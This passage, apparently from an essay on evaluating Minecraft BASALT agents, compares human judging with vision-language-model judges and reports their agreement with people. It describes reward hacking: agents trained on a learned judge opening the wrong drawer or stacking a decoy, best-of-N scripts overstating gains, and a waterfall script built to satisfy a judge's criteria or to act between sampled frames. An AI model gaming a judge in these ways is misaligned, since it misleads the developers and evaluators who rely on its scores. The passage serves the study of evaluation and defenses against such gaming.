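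This argument is convincing against complaints about noise but weaker against complaints about bias, because biased judges can also give a precise score for the wrong thing. Human judging is better only where the judges' shared errors are smaller than the program's, which is very likely for the beauty of a waterfall or the style of a house.

It is doubtful that the factual questions on the same form need human judges. A program that reads the game state could answer most of them, and it would detect a broken wall even if a hurried judge skipped that part of the video. The organisers could have checked such facts privately with a program and used the judges only for location, style and looks. Each judge would then have had fewer questions to answer, and the program would have produced success rates that can be compared from one year to the next, such as the share of worlds in which an agent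 penned two animals of the same kind.

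## Automated judges and the return of a success test

Nobody has written a program that can score a waterfall for beauty or a house for style, but a trained model might be able to. Most automated judges are now vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images.

Automated judges are attractive mainly because they are cheaper and faster than people. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a Minecraft benchmark with thousands of tasks, reports that its automated judge labelled 30 samples 4.8 times as fast as people and at about an eighth of the cost. If those ratios held for BASALT, the 137 comparisons needed to confirm a 60 to 40 lead would take about two and a half hours instead of twelve, and cost about $83 instead of $670. A fixed model can also reproduce its scores years later, as long as researchers can still run the same version.

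In their 2023 benchmark paper, Milani and colleagues proposed using automated judges for quick feedback during development, but still required human evaluators for final scores. They published the human verdicts partly so that others could build such judges. They also added a fifth task, obtaining a diamond shovel, which has a programmed reward. Developers can check a learned reward against the programmed one.

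### Matching a video to a sentence

*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained MineCLIP, an early automated judge for Minecraft, on 640,000 pairs of YouTube clips and transcripts. Training raised a clip's score with its own transcript and lowered its score with others. MineCLIP takes a goal in words and 16 frames of video, and returns a number for how well they match. A developer can turn this number into a yes-or-no verdict by setting a threshold.

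Fan and colleagues compared these verdicts with human labels on four tasks, using 100 successful and 100 failed attempts for each. MineCLIP's F1 scores ranged from 97.4 to 100 out of 100. F1 combines the share of real successes that the judge finds with the share of its claimed successes that are real. But the tasks were to find an ocean, find a portal, dig a hole and lay a carpet, and people rarely disagree about whether such tasks have been completed. MineCLIP's 16-frame window is also long enough to recognise an ocean, but it would miss a cow that escaped from its pen two minutes earlier.

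Fan and colleagues then used MineCLIP both to train agents on the four tasks and to score them. By this measure, one agent laid carpet in 97.6% of its test runs. If the agent had instead learned to reach a view that MineCLIP wrongly scores as carpet, those runs would also count as successes.

The results were uneven on tasks with a programmed success test. Agents trained on MineCLIP's score plus a signal for success killed a cow in 83.5% of runs, compared with 48.3% for agents trained on a hand-written reward. For shearing a sheep, the success rates were 12.1% and 52.3%, respectively.

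### Asking a model for a verdict

A general vision-language model can judge attempts at a task without any training on that task. The developer supplies a question and frames from an attempt, and the model returns a yes or no, a score, or a choice between two attempts.

*Creative Agents* (2023) used GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision-language model, to choose between pictures of two Minecraft buildings. The prompt listed correctness, complexity, quality and functionality, and described complexity as the ability to create "large and complex buildings". In BuildVillageHouse, that criterion would favour a mansion over a cottage that matches its neighbours. Pictures of the buildings also might not show damage the agent did to the village.

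Models asked for a plain verdict tend to count too many failures as successes. *VLAW* (2026), which trains robot policies, found this problem with its judge and therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts, though a stricter threshold can also reject real successes.

*Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) tested two models on 60 clips that showed a failure or didn't show the outcome. When asked directly for a score, the models gave a positive reward to 50 and 57 of the clips. A system that gathered evidence in several steps before scoring reduced these numbers to 0 and 3. The reference labels were also automatic, so the test doesn't show how often people would have agreed.

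### Marking against written criteria

Zheng and colleagues' judge works in two stages. First, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, reads the task description and writes criteria under six headings: task progress, action control, material usage, efficiency, error recognition and creative attempts. Then it receives the criteria and every 30th frame of the video, or one every 1.5 seconds at Minecraft's frame rate. It must cite evidence from the frames for each heading before giving a score from 0 to 1. A person can check this evidence, which makes a wrong score easier to spot.

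The judge can still miss anything that happens between the sampled frames, and the criteria can leave out part of the goal. In the prompt for writing criteria, the example for building a house defines task progress as four walls, a roof and a door. It lists uniquely shaped rooms and distinctive decorations as creative attempts. The scoring prompt excludes artistic quality from task progress. None of these criteria test whether a house suits its village, and a uniquely shaped room could make it suit the village less.

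### How often the judges agree with people

To test their judge, Zheng and colleagues collected 500 videos of people and agents attempting 60 tasks. Twenty expert players compared pairs of videos, and 236 of the pairs had a clear winner. The table gives each judge's F1 score for predicting the winner. All the judges except MineCLIP used written criteria.

| Judge | Survive | Build | Craft | Mine | Explore | Average |
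|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MiniCPM (open model) | 65 | 43 | 80 | 59 | 53 | 60.0 |
| JarvisVLA (open model) | 73 | 62 | 73 | 84 | 65 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

Random guessing would score about 50 if the two answers were equally common, so MineCLIP's near-perfect results on holes and oceans didn't carry over to these comparisons. GPT-4o did much better, including on building, but was weaker on crafting, where small details on the screen matter.

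The 91.5% agreement that Zheng and colleagues report is the average of the F1 scores for the six headings. The score for task progress alone was 84. They also excluded pairs that the players called a tie or considered equally bad. Draws are common on BASALT, so an automated judge there would have to compare many such pairs.

The players also gave 227 ratings of single videos. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs was 0.78 for task progress and 0.63 for creativity, where 1 is perfect. Between two people, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.69. GPT-4o's ratings were therefore nearly as consistent with a person's as another person's were, and both correlations were lower for creativity.

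Newer models can be good at spotting visible facts. *Non-penetrating World Models* (2026) tested four of them on generated videos, some of which broke a rule about solid objects. Three annotators labelled a random sample, and a majority agreed on the label for 269 videos, 44 of which were violations. Claude Opus 5.5 found 91% of the violations, and 78% of the violations it reported were real. GPT-6 Astra found 81%, and 92% of those it reported were real. The two open models found fewer than 60%.

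Results are more mixed when a model judges which video is better. In *LabInstruct* (2026), which covers instructional videos for laboratory work, a model agreed with people on 72.9% of comparisons that weren't ties. Four human raters agreed with each other 80.7% of the time, though not on the same kind of comparison. The model also ranked video generators less reliably on single tasks than over the whole benchmark. *VGI-Bench* (2026) found the lowest agreement on physical manipulation, where a judge that receives only some of the frames can miss a decisive detail.

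At the optimistic end, the automatic judges in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other on nearly all criteria. At the other end, *ManimAgent* (2026), a paper on a system that makes educational animations, reported a correlation of −0.17 between its model's scores and human ratings of quality. The sample was only 37 videos, so this result is consistent with no relationship. The paper based its claims about quality on the human ratings.

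A judge that did well in one of these studies might therefore do badly on BASALT. The most direct test would be to have a current model judge the 3,049 pairs of videos that BASALT's human judges compared, and measure its agreement with them separately for draws and for each question. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### A judge that entrants can call is a reward function

An automated judge takes a recording and returns a score. If entrants can run it as often as they like, it fits the definition of a reward function, and adding a threshold turns it into a success predicate. The task description is still vague, but entrants can ignore it and maximise the score.

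Researchers already use judges this way. Zheng and colleagues' software lets developers train agents on its scores, and *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) proposes using a vision-language model's success verdicts as the reward. The trained agent can be useless if the judge makes too many mistakes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a vision-language model's scores for the Assemble-Nut task. The scores rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

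Exploiting a judge doesn't require training. A programmer or coding agent can write 100 versions of a script and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the script's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of 100 scores will be about 3.5σ above the average, but half of that lead comes from error, so the chosen script is only about 1.8σ better than average.

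The real share of the lead is σ² / (σ² + τ²), where σ and τ are the standard deviations of quality and error. If τ is three times σ, the share falls to a tenth. The winning script then scores about 7.9σ above average but is only 0.8σ better than average. A judge's scores can therefore help a developer find improvements while greatly overstating their size.

### The robot that opened the wrong drawer

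The clearest measurement of this problem comes from robotics. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames and an instruction. The researchers used the simulator's records, which Robometer didn't receive, to determine what the robot had done.

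Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer instead in 14.1%. The table shows the change in percentage points after training on different rewards.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned judge | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with other drawers put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

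A developer who checked only the success rate would conclude that Robometer had worked. Its overall accuracy was also misleading. Given a random success and a random failure from the robot's initial attempts, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise.

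Luo and colleagues explain why both outcomes became more common. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for moving far from the initial policy π₀. In theory, the best policy gives each possible attempt x a probability proportional to

π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where r is the judge's score and a larger β means a stronger penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while the overall average was 0.32. Training therefore favoured both over the attempts in which little happened, even though the judge scored successes slightly higher.

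The effect was larger when the robot had to stack a bright red cube with a similar decoy beside it. The researchers predicted from the scores of its initial attempts which of three arrangements would cause trouble. In that arrangement, training on Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. In the other two, the share fell to zero. The drawer result also held on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure.

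BASALT agents could have the same problem. Most early attempts at BuildVillageHouse would probably produce no building and score close to zero. A windowless cube with a door would score well above that, so training could make such cubes more common, along with good houses.

### A waterfall written for the judge

Suppose a judge for MakeWaterfall uses three criteria: water falls from a height, the final picture shows the whole waterfall, and the picture includes some scenery. A script could meet all three almost anywhere by pouring water from a stone pillar, walking 15 blocks away and turning round with the horizon in view, though few people would call the result beautiful.

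A programmer with access to the judge could also try 50 combinations of pillar height, distance and camera angle, and keep the highest-scoring one. Some of the gain in score might reflect a real improvement, since a better camera angle can also please people. The rest would come from the judge's quirks, such as giving higher scores to pictures with a lot of sky.

If the judge doesn't check whether the agent poured the water, an agent could pass by walking up to a natural waterfall and ending the episode. A criterion about pouring would help, but the agent might use the bucket for less than the 1.5 seconds between sampled frames, so the judge could miss it.

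With access to a judge, entrants can also see whether a change has helped. Teams that train agents probably benefit most, but the same access lets a coding agent improve a script without waiting for a person.

### Hidden judges, second judges and human checks

Organisers can keep the judge secret. *BlenderWorld* (2026), a benchmark for creating 3D scenes, runs its agents and its judge in separate containers and hides the marking criteria from the agents. This stops an agent from reading the criteria or testing thousands of variations against them. It is less effective against guessing, since anyone can predict that a judge of houses will check for walls and a roof. A secret judge also can't give developers the feedback it was meant to provide. Organisers could publish one judge for development and keep another secret for scoring.

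Using different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *MiVE* (2026), a video-editing method, scored its results with one model and repeated the evaluation with a second, and both rankings largely matched a human study. But Robometer and RoboReward-8B both rewarded opening the wrong drawer, so if an agent had been trained with one, checking it with the other might not have revealed the problem. Two models trained on similar data may well both give higher scores to large houses or blue sky.

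Human checks are more reliable if people look for the right thing. Luo and colleagues suggest that, before training, people label the initial policy's attempts as successes, wrong-object failures or other failures. If the judge scores wrong-object failures above the attempts they would replace, training is likely to make those failures more common. This prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, including seven where they made it in advance. Each check used between 120 and 512 attempts, which would take people roughly 5 to 23 hours to watch at the pace of BASALT's 2022 judges.

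But someone has to think of a likely mistake before labelling it. For the house, it might be a cube, a copy of a neighbour's house or a mansion in the wrong style. Training can also produce mistakes that never appeared in the first attempts, so people need to look at new videos as the agent changes. As a precaution, *VoyagerVision* checks the model's verdicts on its Minecraft building tests by hand and publishes the corrected results.

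Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward without any labels. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the scene again and had Robometer score the new pictures. An attempt that moved the wrong drawer then earned nothing, because the drawer appeared untouched. This works when the mistake is moving the wrong object, but there is no similar way to correct the score of an ugly waterfall. The method also requires control of the simulator during training, which BASALT's competition rules didn't allow.

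The ranking's strongest protection is the rule that people give the final scores. An entrant who exploits a public automated judge during development may submit an agent that people dislike, and that agent will lose to one they prefer. The rule doesn't cover papers that report only automated scores, and the cost of human judging will tempt many researchers to write them.

### Judges as a way of learning from people

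One could object that BASALT set out to encourage optimising against a learned judge. In Christiano and colleagues' experiment, the network that supplied the reward for Hopper's backflip was an automated judge trained on people's choices. Milani and colleagues include this approach, known as reward modelling, among the techniques for learning from human feedback. On this view, the method is supposed to produce a reward learned from people, and the errors in that reward are part of what the benchmark should measure.

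The objection is convincing when a team builds the automated judge and people score the agent. The team could train its judge on the published comparisons, use it to train an agent and submit the agent to new human judges. If the agent had learned to build stone posts, its score from those judges would show that the team's method had failed.

The argument is less convincing when the organisers supply the judge and also use it for the final ranking. The organisers have then already done the learning from people, and entrants only have to maximise a given function, as in any other reinforcement-learning benchmark. An agent could win with posts that people dislike, and the leaderboard wouldn't show it.

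General models are a harder case. GPT-4o learned from much human writing and feedback, but not from anyone's comparisons of BASALT waterfalls. MineCLIP learned from what people said in their videos, which is human data but not a judgement of an agent's behaviour. An entrant who uses such a model as a reward relies on human preferences that someone else collected for other purposes. If this produced waterfalls that people liked, the result would be useful to anyone who wants to avoid collecting new feedback. However, researchers would learn little about which method learns best from new feedback unless they also trained an agent with the same model and added human comparisons for the task.
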